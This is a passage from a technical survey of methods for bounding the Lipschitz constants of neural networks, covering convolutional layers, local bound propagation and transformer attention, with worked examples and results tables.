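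Power iteration can avoid building the full matrix, because multiplying by it just means running the layer, but its estimates approach the norm from below. Gram iteration approaches the norm from above but requires multiplying matrices together. In *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, Blaise Delattre and colleagues make this practical by breaking the large matrix into many small ones.

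They assume circular padding, in which a window that leaves the image on one side re-enters on the opposite side. A wave pattern of one spatial frequency then leaves the layer with the same frequency, and only its strength and phase in each channel change. A small matrix describes that change. The example layer has 1,024 frequencies, each with a 64-by-64 matrix, which makes 4.2 million entries in total. The layer's norm is the largest norm among these small matrices. The algorithm is:

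1. Take the Fourier transform of the kernel to get one matrix D for each frequency.
2. Divide each D by its Frobenius norm, to prevent overflow, and record the factor.
3. Replace each D by D\*D, where D\* is the transpose of D with complex conjugates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been N squarings.
5. Take the Frobenius norm of each result, undo the recorded scaling and take the square root N times. The largest of these values is the bound.

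If D has singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, with σ₁ the largest, N squarings give

(σ₁^p + σ₂^p + …)^(1/p), with p = 2^(N+1)

The sum contains σ₁^p and no negative terms, so the result is never below σ₁, however early the program stops. With c singular values, the sum is at most c·σ₁^p, so the result is too large by at most a factor of c^(1/p), which occurs when all the singular values are equal. For 64 channels, the maximum overestimate is 6.7% after five squarings and 1.6% after seven. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) extends the method to other matrix norms. The results are still upper bounds if the norm of a product never exceeds the product of the norms.

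Delattre and colleagues multiplied the layer bounds for several classifiers trained on ImageNet. They compared the products with those from 100 steps of power iteration per layer with zero padding. Most networks use this padding, which surrounds the image with zeros. "Fantastic four", by Singla and colleagues, is a faster approximation that takes the smallest of four matrix norms. The last column gives the time needed to calculate the circular norms exactly.

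| Network | Gram iteration, relative to reference | Fantastic four, relative to reference | Time for Gram iteration | Time for exact norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 1.14 | 23.9 | 0.10 s | 525 s |
| ResNet18 | 1.47 | 87.9 | 0.04 s | 185 s |
| ResNet50 | 1.68 | 3,338 | 0.10 s | 377 s |
| ResNet152 | 1.92 | 83,900 | 0.26 s | 725 s |

ResNet152, the deepest network in the test, has about 150 layers, so its factor of 1.92 is an excess of only 0.4% per layer, while the factor of 83,900 is about 8% per layer. Gram iteration and the exact calculation gave the same ratio for ResNet152, so nearly all of the remaining excess comes from assuming circular padding. These ratios measure how accurately each method computes the product bound, not how far that bound is from the network's true Lipschitz constant.

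Circular padding can also make the norm too small. For a strip of three pixels and the kernel (1, −1), which subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from it, the norm is 1.732 with circular padding and 1.802 with zero padding. Delattre and colleagues found no such case among the layers of ResNet18, where their bound was always above the reference. A user who needs a certified bound can surround the image with enough zeros that no window wraps around onto real pixels. For a 3-by-3 kernel and 32-by-32 images, this takes 34 by 34 frequencies. In the strip example, one extra pixel raises the circular norm to 2, which is a valid bound.

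Gram iteration is also fast enough for training. Delattre and colleagues used it to penalise ResNet18 layers whose norms were above 1. On CIFAR-10, an epoch took 32 seconds instead of 11, and test accuracy was 93.5% compared with 93.3% without the penalty. On ImageNet, the extra time was only about 5%.

### A bound for every image size

Gram iteration needs more matrices as the images get larger. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) avoids this by bounding the layer's norm with the spectral norm of the kernel itself, treated as a four-dimensional array, or tensor. The dimensions are output channel, input channel, row and column. The tensor's spectral norm is the largest absolute value of

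Σ K_abij · u_a · v_b · s_i · t_j

over all vectors u, v, s and t of length 1, which may have complex entries.

The bound follows from the Fourier matrices. At each frequency, D is a weighted sum of the kernel's slices, and each weight is the product of a vertical and a horizontal wave factor, both of absolute value 1. For a k-by-k kernel, the vertical factors form a vector of Euclidean norm √k, and so do the horizontal ones. The norm of D is therefore at most √k · √k = k times the tensor norm. This holds at every frequency, so the same bound applies to images of every size, with circular or zero padding.

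For the 2-by-2 kernel of ones, the tensor norm is 2 and the bound is 4, which is exact for circular padding. For other kernels, the bound can be too large by a factor of k. For example, a 3-by-3 kernel with a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere only copies the image, so the convolution has norm 1, but the bound is 3.

*Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* reports that its bound is noticeably more accurate than earlier bounds that do not depend on image size, and that networks generalise better when the bound is used as a training penalty. But computing a tensor norm exactly is hard in general. The usual algorithm improves one vector at a time and approaches the maximum from below, so the value it converges to is not a certified upper bound.

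### Layers as time steps

Both of these methods bound single layers, so the bound for the whole network is still the product of the layer bounds. GLipSDP ("general LipSDP"), a semidefinite program from 2024, analyses the layers together. It treats the network as a system that changes over time, with one time step per layer.

Let Δ_k be the change in the output of layer k when the network's input changes by Δ₀. GLipSDP looks for matrices X_k such that

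Δ_kᵀ · X_k · Δ_k ≤ Δ_(k−1)ᵀ · X_(k−1) · Δ_(k−1)

holds for every layer. At the input, X₀ is γ²I, and at the output the last X is I. Chaining the inequalities gives ‖Δf‖² ≤ γ²‖Δ₀‖², so γ is a Lipschitz bound, and the program makes it as small as possible. For a dense layer with a ReLU, the condition is that this matrix has no negative eigenvalue:

| | Δ_(k−1) | Δ_k |
|---|---|---|
| **Δ_(k−1)** | X_(k−1) | −W_kᵀT_k |
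| **Δ_k** | −T_kW_k | 2T_k − X_k |

ECLipsE passes a similar matrix from each layer to the next, but fixes each matrix before processing the next layer. GLipSDP optimizes all the matrices together, and for dense networks its optimum equals LipSDP's.

For a convolution, X_k would have a row for every pixel of every channel. GLipSDP shrinks the problem by using the same small matrix, with one row per channel, at every pixel. It then describes the convolution as a scan across the image with a short memory. The strip example shows how this works. Let u be the change in the current pixel and x the change in the previous one, so that the output changes by u − x. At every pixel,

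(u − x)² + 2u² ≤ 4u² + 2x²

because the right-hand side exceeds the left by (u + x)². The term 2u² is what this pixel hands on to its right neighbour, where it appears as 2x². When the inequalities for all pixels are added, these terms cancel along the strip, apart from a non-negative one at the end. What remains is that the squared output changes add up to at most 4 times the squared input changes. The norm is therefore at most 2 for a strip of any length.

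In an image, the scan runs in two directions. It can store the last two pixels of the current row and carry two partial sums down to the next rows. For a 3-by-3 kernel with 64 input and 64 output channels, these pixels and sums amount to 256 numbers. With the input and output pixels included, the matrix has 384 rows, regardless of image size.

This approach loses some accuracy. For a strip of three pixels, the true norm is 1.802, but the scan can't give a bound below 2 because its bound must hold for strips of every length. With 14 pixels the true norm is 1.988, so this loss shrinks quickly as the strip gets longer. Using the same X_k at every pixel also restricts the program, since pixels near the border may need different values.

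GLipSDP's developers tested it on the convolutional parts of MNIST classifiers, with 2 to 16 layers, 8 to 32 channels and images of 14 by 14 pixels. LipSDP ran out of memory on all but the smallest networks. Where it did run, its bound was tighter than GLipSDP's but took over 5,000 times as long to compute. CLipSDP, an earlier method that also uses the scan but puts all layers into one large matrix, gave the same bounds as GLipSDP but was slower, especially on deep networks.

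### Pooling, residual and sorting layers

Image classifiers also contain pooling layers. Max pooling replaces each small window of pixels with its largest value. If the windows don't overlap, the Lipschitz constant of max pooling is 1. If they overlap, one pixel can be the largest in several windows and change all of their outputs. With 3-by-3 windows starting every two pixels, a pixel can lie in four windows, and the constant is √4 = 2. Average pooling is linear, and with non-overlapping 2-by-2 windows its constant is ½.

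A residual layer adds its input x to the output of a function g, giving x + g(x). The simplest bound on its Lipschitz constant is 1 plus the constant of g, which ignores any cancellation between the two terms. For example, this bound is 2 for x − ReLU(x), but the true constant is 1. GLipSDP includes the added input in the layer's matrix and gets the correct value for this example.

Sorting activations such as MaxMin don't satisfy LipSDP's slope inequalities. One can write MaxMin with ReLUs:

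max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

min(x₁, x₂) = x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

But *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* shows that LipSDP then returns √2 for a single MaxMin, although sorting never increases distances and the true constant is 1. The cause is the same as in Network B. The two ReLUs receive opposite numbers, so they are never both on, but the slope inequalities allow them to be. If they were, both outputs would equal x₁, and a change of 1 in x₁ would move the pair by √2.

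Patricia Pauli and colleagues, who wrote that paper, instead use two facts about sorting. Sorting a group of numbers never increases the distance between two inputs, and it leaves the group's sum unchanged. Each group gets a non-negative multiplier for the distance and a multiplier for the sum, which can have either sign because the sum condition is an equation. For MaxMin, this gives two multipliers per pair of neurons, as many as in LipSDP-Neuron. GLipSDP can handle sorting in convolutional layers in the same way.

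### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

GLipSDP's developers also computed bounds for complete classifiers on a laptop. Where a network was too large, they split it into subnetworks and multiplied the bounds. LeNet-5 is a classic small network with convolutions, pooling and dense layers. The last three columns give normalised bounds and times:

| Network | Product bound | GLipSDP | GLipSDP, split | LipSDP, split |
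|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 423.7 | 0.48 in 126 s | 0.56 in 117 s | 0.69 in 17 s |
| MNIST, 2 convolutional and 2 dense layers | 16.06 | 0.44 in 909 s | 0.65 in 329 s | 0.60 in 2 h |
| MNIST, 4 convolutional and 3 dense layers | 1.6 × 10⁷ | out of memory | 0.034 in 44 min | 0.81 in 11 min |
| MNIST, 18-layer dense residual network | 4.4 × 10⁵ | 0.016 in 59 s | 0.13 in 4 s | 0.29 in 1 s |
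| MNIST, 18-layer convolutional residual network | 7.8 × 10⁸ | 0.46 in 98 s | 0.77 in 36 s | 0.13 in 21.5 h |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 | 4,876 | 0.65 in 152 s | 0.72 in 97 s | 0.64 in 22 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6 convolutional and 2 dense layers | 1.7 × 10⁷ | out of memory | 0.72 in 2.4 h | no result |

The 18-layer convolutional network is the deepest that GLipSDP bounded without splitting it. LipSDP's bound was 3.7 times smaller even though it split the network, so the scan lost more accuracy here than the splitting did. LipSDP also gave a slightly tighter bound on the CIFAR-10 version of LeNet-5, and the developers suspect that their treatment of max pooling is part of the reason. On the dense residual network, which has no convolutions to approximate, GLipSDP's bound was 61 times smaller than the product bound.

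Few of these bounds are small enough to certify a useful radius. For the MNIST network with two convolutional layers, GLipSDP's bound is 7.04, so a margin of 1 gives a certified radius of 0.10. For the 18-layer convolutional network, even LipSDP's bound is about 98 million, so a margin of 10 gives a radius of 7 × 10⁻⁸.

### Cutting the image into tiles

Sulehman and Mu's method, dynamic convolutional partition, applies LipSDP to smaller networks. It first cuts a block of convolutional layers by depth, as Fazlyab and colleagues did, then divides the output image of each piece into a d-by-d grid of tiles. Each tile depends only on a patch of the input, so the tile and its patch form a network small enough for LipSDP, which can run on the tiles in parallel. A backward search from the last layer picks cuts that keep every LipSDP matrix below the size limit.

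If L_ij is the bound for the tile in row i and column j, the theorem for recombining them gives

L ≤ (Σ L_ij⁴)^(1/4)

The proof treats the input patches as separate, but neighbouring patches usually overlap. A change to a shared pixel then affects several tiles at once, and the formula can give too small a value. For example, a 2-by-2 kernel of ones on a 3-by-3 image, without padding, has four output pixels. If each is treated as a tile, each tile has a constant of 2, and the formula gives 2.83, but the layer's norm is 3. Raising every input pixel by 1 gives an input change of length 3 and an output change of length 8, a ratio of about 2.67. A pattern with more weight near the centre can raise this ratio to 3.

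For example, a pixel change of 1, 2, 1 in each outer row and 2, 4, 2 in the middle row has length 6 and moves the output by 18.

Replacing the fourth powers with squares gives a valid bound, (Σ L_ij²)^(1/2), which Sulehman and Mu also state. It equals 4 in this example. For a d-by-d grid, it is at most √d times the published formula, so multiplying a published result by √d once for each piece gives a valid bound.

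That correction matters for their MNIST network, which has two convolutional layers with 5-by-5 kernels. The product bound was 91.31, and the method returned 65.84 in 864 seconds. The largest LipSDP matrix had 1,304 rows, exactly as many as a 2-by-2 grid of equal tiles requires. With that grid, the correction is √2 and raises the result to 93.1, slightly above the product bound.

The method took 445 seconds on their largest trained network, a CIFAR-10 classifier with five convolutional layers and about 17,000 hidden neurons. It lowered the bound from 3.73 × 10⁸ to 1.48 × 10⁶, a factor of about 250, and the correction would reverse only part of this reduction.

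Sulehman and Mu measured the loss of tightness on blocks small enough for LipSDP to handle whole. These had two convolutional layers with orthogonal weights, so their product bound is 1:

| Channels | LipSDP | With tiles | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 21% |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 28% |

The increase would be larger with the valid formula. But on random seven-layer networks with up to 14 channels, the tiled method took on average 55% less time than LipSDP split only by depth, and its uncorrected bounds were similar. Finer grids were even faster but gave looser bounds.

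## Bounds that hold only near a given input

The bounds for convolutional networks in the last section hold for every image, and most are too large to certify a useful radius. But a certificate for one image only needs a Lipschitz bound that holds in a small region around that image. Inside such a region, many neurons never switch between active and inactive, so a method can ignore every activation pattern in which they do.

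When Network B's inputs lie between 1 and 2, for example, the first neuron is always on and the second is always off, so the bound falls from 2 to the true value of 1.

### From neuron ranges to the Jacobian

The usual way to find out which neurons can switch is bound propagation, which passes ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers. A local Lipschitz bound takes three steps:

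1. Compute a range for the number each neuron receives. If each network input can move by at most r, the number a first-layer neuron receives can move by at most r times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The resulting output ranges give input ranges for the second layer, and so on.
2. Turn each range into a range of slopes. A ReLU is on, off or undecided, as in LipBaB, the exact search described earlier. The slope of tanh is steepest at zero, so a range from −1 to 2 gives slopes from 0.07 to 1.
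3. Use the slopes to bound the Jacobian's entries and then its norm, as LipBaB does for each of its regions.

Plain ranges can be very wasteful. Take the function

h(x) = ReLU(ReLU(3 + x) + ReLU(3 − x) − 5)

for x between −1 and 1. Both inner neurons are always on, their changes cancel, and h is always 1, so the local constant is 0. The first step gives each inner neuron an output between 2 and 4, and the outer neuron therefore an input between −1 and 3. That leaves the outer neuron undecided, with a slope s between 0 and 1. The derivative of h with respect to each inner neuron's output is s. If a program stores this as two separate ranges and subtracts one from the other, it gets a derivative between −1 and 1, and a bound of 1.

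The program first discarded the fact that one inner neuron falls when the other rises, and then the fact that the two derivatives are equal.

Linear bound propagation avoids the first loss. When a neuron's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, its output lies below the line u(z − l)/(u − l) and above any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. Substituting these lines back through the layers bounds every neuron by linear functions of the network's input, where opposing effects can cancel. In the example, the inner neurons are on and need no relaxation, so the outer neuron receives (3 + x) + (3 − x) − 5 = 1 and is always on.

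### Fast-Lip and RecurJac

Lily Weng and colleagues introduced Fast-Lip, an early method of this kind for ReLU networks, in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018). With one hidden layer, each Jacobian entry is a sum over neurons of outgoing weight × slope × incoming weight. Fast-Lip calculates the entry's upper limit by using the highest possible slope in every positive term and the lowest in every negative one, and does the reverse for the lower limit. Each layer takes about as much computation as the matrix products in an ordinary run of the network, which makes the method at least a hundred times faster than linear-programming methods.

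Fast-Lip bounds each Jacobian entry separately, so its bounds on two entries can use different slopes for the same neuron. For example, the four-neuron network |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂| has a Lipschitz constant of 2 in the maximum norm. If all its neurons are undecided, each of its two Jacobian entries ranges from −2 to 2, so Fast-Lip's bound is 4.

Fast-Lip computes the ranges layer by layer, so the losses accumulate with depth. According to *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018), Fast-Lip gives non-trivial robustness guarantees only for networks with fewer than four layers.

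RecurJac works backwards from the output to find neurons whose slopes it can fix. Suppose the derivative of the network's output with respect to some neuron's output is always positive. The upper limit of a Jacobian entry then uses that neuron's highest slope if the incoming weight is positive, and its lowest if the weight is negative. With its slope fixed, the neuron only multiplies by a number, so RecurJac merges it into the neighbouring weight matrices. This leaves the Jacobian of a shallower network, which RecurJac bounds the same way. For h, the merged weight is 1 − 1 = 0, so the bound is 0 even with the outer neuron undecided.

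The recursion multiplies Fast-Lip's running time by at most the number of layers. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it lowered the local bounds by up to a factor of 100. It also works for tanh, sigmoid and any other activation whose slope is bounded and never negative.

### Lines instead of intervals

RecurJac can't fix a slope when the derivative behind it may be positive or negative. Call that derivative Y, and suppose it lies between −1.5 and 1.5 while the neuron's slope s lies between 0 and 1. RecurJac then uses only the fact that s·Y is between −1.5 and 1.5. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, use two sloping lines:

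(Y − 1.5)/2 ≤ s·Y ≤ (Y + 1.5)/2

The lines are 1.5 apart, half the width of RecurJac's interval. Shi and colleagues proved that no other pair of lines is tighter. The lines also keep Y in the expression, so the program can keep substituting until it reaches the output weights, which are plain numbers. A similar line bounds each absolute value in the norm.

"Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation" treats the calculation of the Jacobian as a second network that runs backwards from the output, and applies linear bound propagation to it. Existing GPU software can do this, and handles convolutions without writing out their full matrices. RecurJac is the special case in which some of the bounding lines are horizontal.

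They computed maximum-norm bounds around the first 100 test images of three datasets. These are the averages, without branching:

| Network | Product bound | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues | Their time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers of 20 neurons | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 s |
| MNIST, 2 convolutional and 2 dense layers | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2 convolutional and 2 dense layers | 1.7 million | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 s |
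| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional and 2 dense layers | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 30 s |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 2 convolutional and 2 dense layers | 1.5 million | 24,032 | 4,557 | 95 s |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 4 convolutional and 2 dense layers | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

The larger CIFAR-10 network has about 94,000 hidden neurons, far more than LipSDP or any exact method can handle. Its bound is about 350 times smaller than the product bound, but is still 1.05 million, so even a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.000005. Shi and colleagues say that networks with tens of convolutional layers cannot yet be handled.

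The ranges can also show whether each Jacobian entry is positive or negative. For a network that predicts whether a person has a high income, Shi and colleagues proved for 98 of 100 people that the score rises with weekly working hours, over the full range of hours, when the other inputs stay fixed. With RecurJac, the proof succeeded for 95.

### What branching adds

Shi and colleagues can tighten a bound further with branch and bound. For up to 60 seconds, their program repeatedly splits on the undecided neuron that it estimates contributes most to the bound's looseness.

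On the small MNIST network, this lowered the average bound from 688 to 397 (42%). On the MNIST network with convolutions, it lowered the bound by only 0.3%, from 5,473 to 5,459. That network has about 9,000 hidden neurons, so only a tiny share of the possible cases can be split in a minute.

Splitting also doesn't remove every impossible pattern. Each split fixes one neuron and leaves the ranges of the others unchanged. For Network B with inputs between −1 and 1, splitting on both neurons still produces a case with both on, and the bound stays at 2. LipBaB discards that case because a linear program shows that no input produces it.

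This would explain a small discrepancy in the tests on synthetic data. For a four-layer network with 32 neurons per layer, LipMIP found the exact local constant, 12.32, in 382 seconds. Linear bound propagation gave a bound of 13.24 in 9 seconds. Adding branching lowered the bound to 12.36 after 16 seconds, well before the time limit.

### Slope ranges in the layer-by-layer scheme

Linear bound propagation bounds entries one by one, which suits the maximum norm. Shi and colleagues warn that its bounds may be much looser for the Euclidean norm. Xu and Sivaranjani's ECLipsE-Gen-Local (2025) is an alternative for the Euclidean norm that adds slope ranges to their ECLipsE method.

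ECLipsE already computes the matrix F_k, which describes the ellipsoid of changes that can arrive at layer k. The i-th diagonal entry of F_k is the square of a Lipschitz bound for the number that neuron i receives. In a ball of radius r, that number therefore stays within

(value at the centre) ± r · √(F_k)_ii

ECLipsE-Gen-Local turns this range into slope limits α and β and uses them in the neuron's inequality (a − αz)(βz − a) ≥ 0. It then chooses the layer's multipliers and computes the next ellipsoid. If every neuron in a layer has a fixed slope, the layer is linear and the algorithm merges it with the next. For tanh, the paper's explicit formula for β omits the case where the range includes zero. For a range from −1 to 2, the formula gives a largest slope of 0.42 instead of 1, so an implementation that uses it could produce an invalid final bound.

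Of the three variants, Acc solves a small semidefinite program per layer with one multiplier per neuron, and Fast uses one multiplier per layer. CF replaces the program with a formula that requires lowering every positive α to 0, so a neuron that is always on is treated as one that might be off. On a random network with 60 layers of 100 neurons and a ball of radius 1, Acc gave a bound of 6,496 in 18 minutes, Fast gave 13,917 in under 5 minutes, and CF gave 2.2 million in 2 seconds.

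To see what happens as the region shrinks, Xu and Sivaranjani used random leaky-ReLU networks with 128 neurons per layer:

| Radius | 5 layers, Acc | 5 layers, Fast | 5 layers, CF | 60 layers, Acc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 23.0 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1 | 9.18 | 12.5 | 20.7 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1/5 | 1.61 | 6.86 | 15.2 | 9.3 × 10¹¹ |
| 1/25 | 0.946 | 3.29 | 11.5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1/125 | 0.304 | 0.824 | 10.9 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
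| 1/625 | 0.235 | 0.235 | 10.3 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Jacobian norm at the centre | 0.235 | 0.235 | 0.235 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The Jacobian norm at the centre of the ball is a lower bound on the local constant. At a radius of 1/625, Acc's bounds match this norm on both networks, so they are exact to the precision shown. For larger balls, the comparison is a weak test of accuracy, because the network may be steeper elsewhere in the ball and Xu and Sivaranjani did not sample other points. CF levels off at about 44 times the exact value, probably because it can't use the fact that a neuron is always on.

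On the 60-layer network, Acc's bound falls by a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁶ when the radius shrinks from 1/5 to 1/25, probably because the effect compounds from layer to layer. Narrow ranges in early layers fix more slopes, which makes the next ellipsoid smaller and later ranges narrower still. Wide ranges have the opposite effect, until nearly every neuron is undecided.

Results were similarly split on the 20 random networks with 30 to 70 layers. With a radius of 1, Acc's bound was below 0.01 on 12 networks and between 55 and 37,259 on the other eight. On five of those eight, it was looser than the global bound from LipSDP-Neuron with each network divided into blocks of ten layers.

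On 11 of 20 smaller networks with 5 to 25 layers, global LipSDP-Neuron gave a tighter bound than Acc, although Acc's bound had to hold only within a ball of radius 1. This is partly because the layer-by-layer scheme fixes its multipliers too early. The global version of ECLipsE gave bounds up to nine times as large as LipSDP-Neuron's on these 20 networks, whereas in the 2024 tests the difference was about 1% at most.

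### Where the local advantage ends

As the region grows, more neurons become undecided and the advantage of a local bound shrinks. Shi and colleagues measured this on a three-layer network with 16 inputs and 64 neurons per hidden layer, in the maximum norm:

| Radius | Exact constant | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues | With branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 |
| 0.05 | 15.71 | 16.17 | 16.00 | 15.82 |
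| 0.1 | over 1,000 s | 20.25 | 17.45 | 16.30 |
| 0.2 | over 1,000 s | 65.28 | 40.34 | 32.70 |

For the same network, the global product bound was 33.02, and LipSDP's Euclidean bound, converted to the maximum norm, was 27.27. The local bounds therefore lose their advantage at a radius between 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.2, both unbranched local bounds are worse than the product bound, and a minute of branching doesn't bring the local bound below LipSDP's. Since a global bound is also valid locally, a user can compute both a local and a global bound and keep the smaller.

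Xu and Sivaranjani ran the Fast variant around 20 MNIST images on two networks with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. They trained one normally and the other with a penalty on the size of its Jacobian. The average Euclidean bounds were:

| Radius | Normal training | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| 1/4 | 78.7 | 59.8 |
| 1/8 | 78.6 | 58.3 |
| 1/16 | 71.7 | 55.5 |
| 1/32 | 56.8 | 49.8 |
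| 1/64 | 41.3 | 35.9 |
| 1/128 | 25.9 | 17.2 |
| 1/256 | 17.5 | 7.4 |

At radius 1/2, each network's bound is the same for all 20 images to four decimal places, so the location no longer matters. For the normally trained network, the local bound's advantage is practically gone at radius 1/8. That region is very small, since a change of length 1/8 spread evenly over 784 pixels alters each by 0.0045, about one of the 256 brightness levels in a digital image.

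A certificate is valid only within the ball where its bound holds, so the ball must be at least as large as the radius to be certified but small enough to give a tight bound. For each image, Xu and Sivaranjani tried all eight radii on the penalised network and kept the best certificate. The average certified radius was 0.0122, about six times the 0.0020 from the product bound. Most of this gain comes from the bound at radius 1/2, which is practically global and certifies 0.0079 on average. Using the smaller balls as well increases that average by about 56%.

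These certificates probably greatly understate the network's real robustness. Attacks with changes of length 1/2, about 40 times the average certified radius, succeeded on only 4.25% of the test images. Nearly half of those images were also misclassified at a radius of 1/256.

Unlike a global bound, a local one has to be recomputed for every input. At 30 seconds per image, running linear bound propagation on the larger CIFAR-10 network for all 10,000 test images would take about three and a half days on one GPU. Acc takes 18 minutes per region on the 60-layer network, so 10,000 inputs would take more than four months, and trying several radii for each would multiply that time. Xu and Sivaranjani recommend global methods for large regions. When speed matters, they suggest starting with CF and switching to a slower variant only if CF's bound is too loose.

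## Transformers and language models

Methods such as LipSDP rely on activations with a limited slope. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also contain attention layers, which multiply parts of the input by each other, and the slope of such a product has no limit.

A transformer represents a text as a sequence of vectors called tokens, one for each word or piece of a word. A vision transformer uses one token for each patch of an image. An attention layer updates every token xᵢ in three steps:

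1. Compute a score xᵢᵀAxⱼ for every token xⱼ in the sequence, where A is a matrix of learned weights.
2. Turn the scores into positive weights Pᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The softmax function does this by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials.
3. Output the weighted average of the vectors Vxⱼ, where V is another learned matrix.

Real layers run several such "heads" in parallel, and a bound for the layer adds up the bounds for the heads.

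### Why attention has no global constant

Attention is sensitive to changes in its inputs because of the scores, not the softmax function. If xⱼ is large, a small change in xᵢ changes their score a lot, and the resulting shift in the weights moves the average a long way. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the Lipschitz constant of softmax is ½ in every ℓp norm, and reports measured values of up to 0.4999 on the attention scores of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

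In *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, Hyunjik Kim and colleagues proved that the Lipschitz constant of dot-product attention is therefore infinite. Their argument is simplest when each token is a single number and A is a number a. A token at zero has a score of zero with every token, so it gives all n tokens the same weight. The derivative of its output with respect to its own value is

a · (variance of the tokens) + 1/n

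and the variance has no upper limit.

For example, take the tokens 0, s and −s, with a and V equal to 1. The slope for the token at zero is (1 + 2s²)/3:

| s | Slope with dot-product attention | Slope with L2 attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 67 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 6,667 | 1.00 |

With s = 100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 raises its attention weight on the second token from 33% to 67% and its output from 0 to 57.5.

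The last column shows L2 attention, which Kim and colleagues proposed as a remedy. It replaces the score with minus the squared distance between the two tokens after a learned linear map, so distant tokens get almost no weight. L2 attention has a finite global constant, but their Euclidean bound on it grows roughly as √n · log n, where n is the number of tokens. For 1,024 tokens and a head with 64 dimensions, the bound is about 75 times the norms of the weight matrices. L2 attention also doesn't help to analyse an existing model with ordinary attention.

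### Bounds for tokens of limited size

Dot-product attention does have a finite constant if no token is longer than some radius R. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that for n such tokens

L ≤ √3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n)

The bound grows with the square of the radius and the square root of the sequence length. Language models that generate text use masked attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. For masked attention, n + 1 replaces 4n + 1 in the formula, which roughly halves the bound.

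The token vectors that reach an attention layer in BERT, an early language model from Google, have a length of about 15.5. If A and V were identity matrices, the bound for 100 such tokens would be 8,333. The true constant would be at least 238, which is the slope for a token at zero when the other 99 are split between opposite ends of a diameter of the ball. In this case the bound is at most 35 times the true constant.

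Castin and colleagues also proved that for realistic sequence lengths, the worst case grows at least as fast as √n. They give another bound that does not depend on n, but it grows exponentially with R² and is about 10²¹¹ in the same example.

Castin and colleagues estimated the local Lipschitz constant of attention layers in BERT on passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and found that it grew roughly like the fourth root of the passage length. With tokens they constructed to make the constant as large as possible, it grew at close to the square root of the length. In trained GPT-2, the constant sometimes grew faster than the square root, apparently because longer passages also had larger token vectors.

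### Using the attention weights

Attention can have a small local Lipschitz constant even when the tokens are large. As the tokens grow, each one usually ends up giving nearly all its weight to a single token, and a small change in the input no longer affects which token that is. Castin and colleagues proved that the local constant in this limit is at most ‖V‖√n, except for special arrangements of tokens. The example with tokens 0, 10 and −10 is an exception. The tokens 10 and −10 attend almost entirely to themselves and have a slope of 1, while the token at zero weights all three tokens equally and has a slope of 67.

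Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, use the actual attention weights to get a tighter bound. Let X be the matrix of all tokens and P the matrix of attention weights. The norm of the layer's Jacobian at X is at most

‖V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ · m)

where m is the largest norm of the softmax Jacobian over all tokens. For a token whose two largest attention weights are p₁ and p₂, that norm is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂). It reaches ½ when a token divides its attention equally between two others. It is close to zero when one token gets all the weight, and 1/n when all n tokens get the same weight.

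The three-token example shows how much this helps. It also includes the bound from Specformer, a 2024 training method for vision transformers:

| Bound for tokens 0, 10 and −10 | Value |
|---|---|
| Specformer | 4,800 |
| Castin and colleagues | 625 |
| Yudin and colleagues, without attention weights | 348 |
| Yudin and colleagues, with attention weights | 134 |
| Exact norm of the Jacobian | 67 |

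Yudin and colleagues tested their estimate for the softmax part on ViT-L, a large vision transformer. It was on average 3.5% above the exact norm, while the corresponding formula from *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* was 85% too high. For whole attention layers, their bound was tighter than the earlier ones on 5,000 ImageNet images. The remaining looseness comes mostly from the factor 2‖X‖²‖A‖, which is calculated as if the tokens, A and the softmax all stretched the same direction most.

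This formula bounds the slope at one input, but a certificate needs a bound that holds throughout a ball. Replacing m with its maximum of ½, ‖P‖ with √n and ‖X‖ with its largest value in the ball gives such a bound, but discards the information about the attention weights. Yudin and colleagues use their formula mainly as a training penalty. On the CIFAR-100 image dataset, the penalty raised accuracy under one standard attack from 13.1% to 18.9% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91.1% to 88.8%.

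### Normalisation, residual connections and depth

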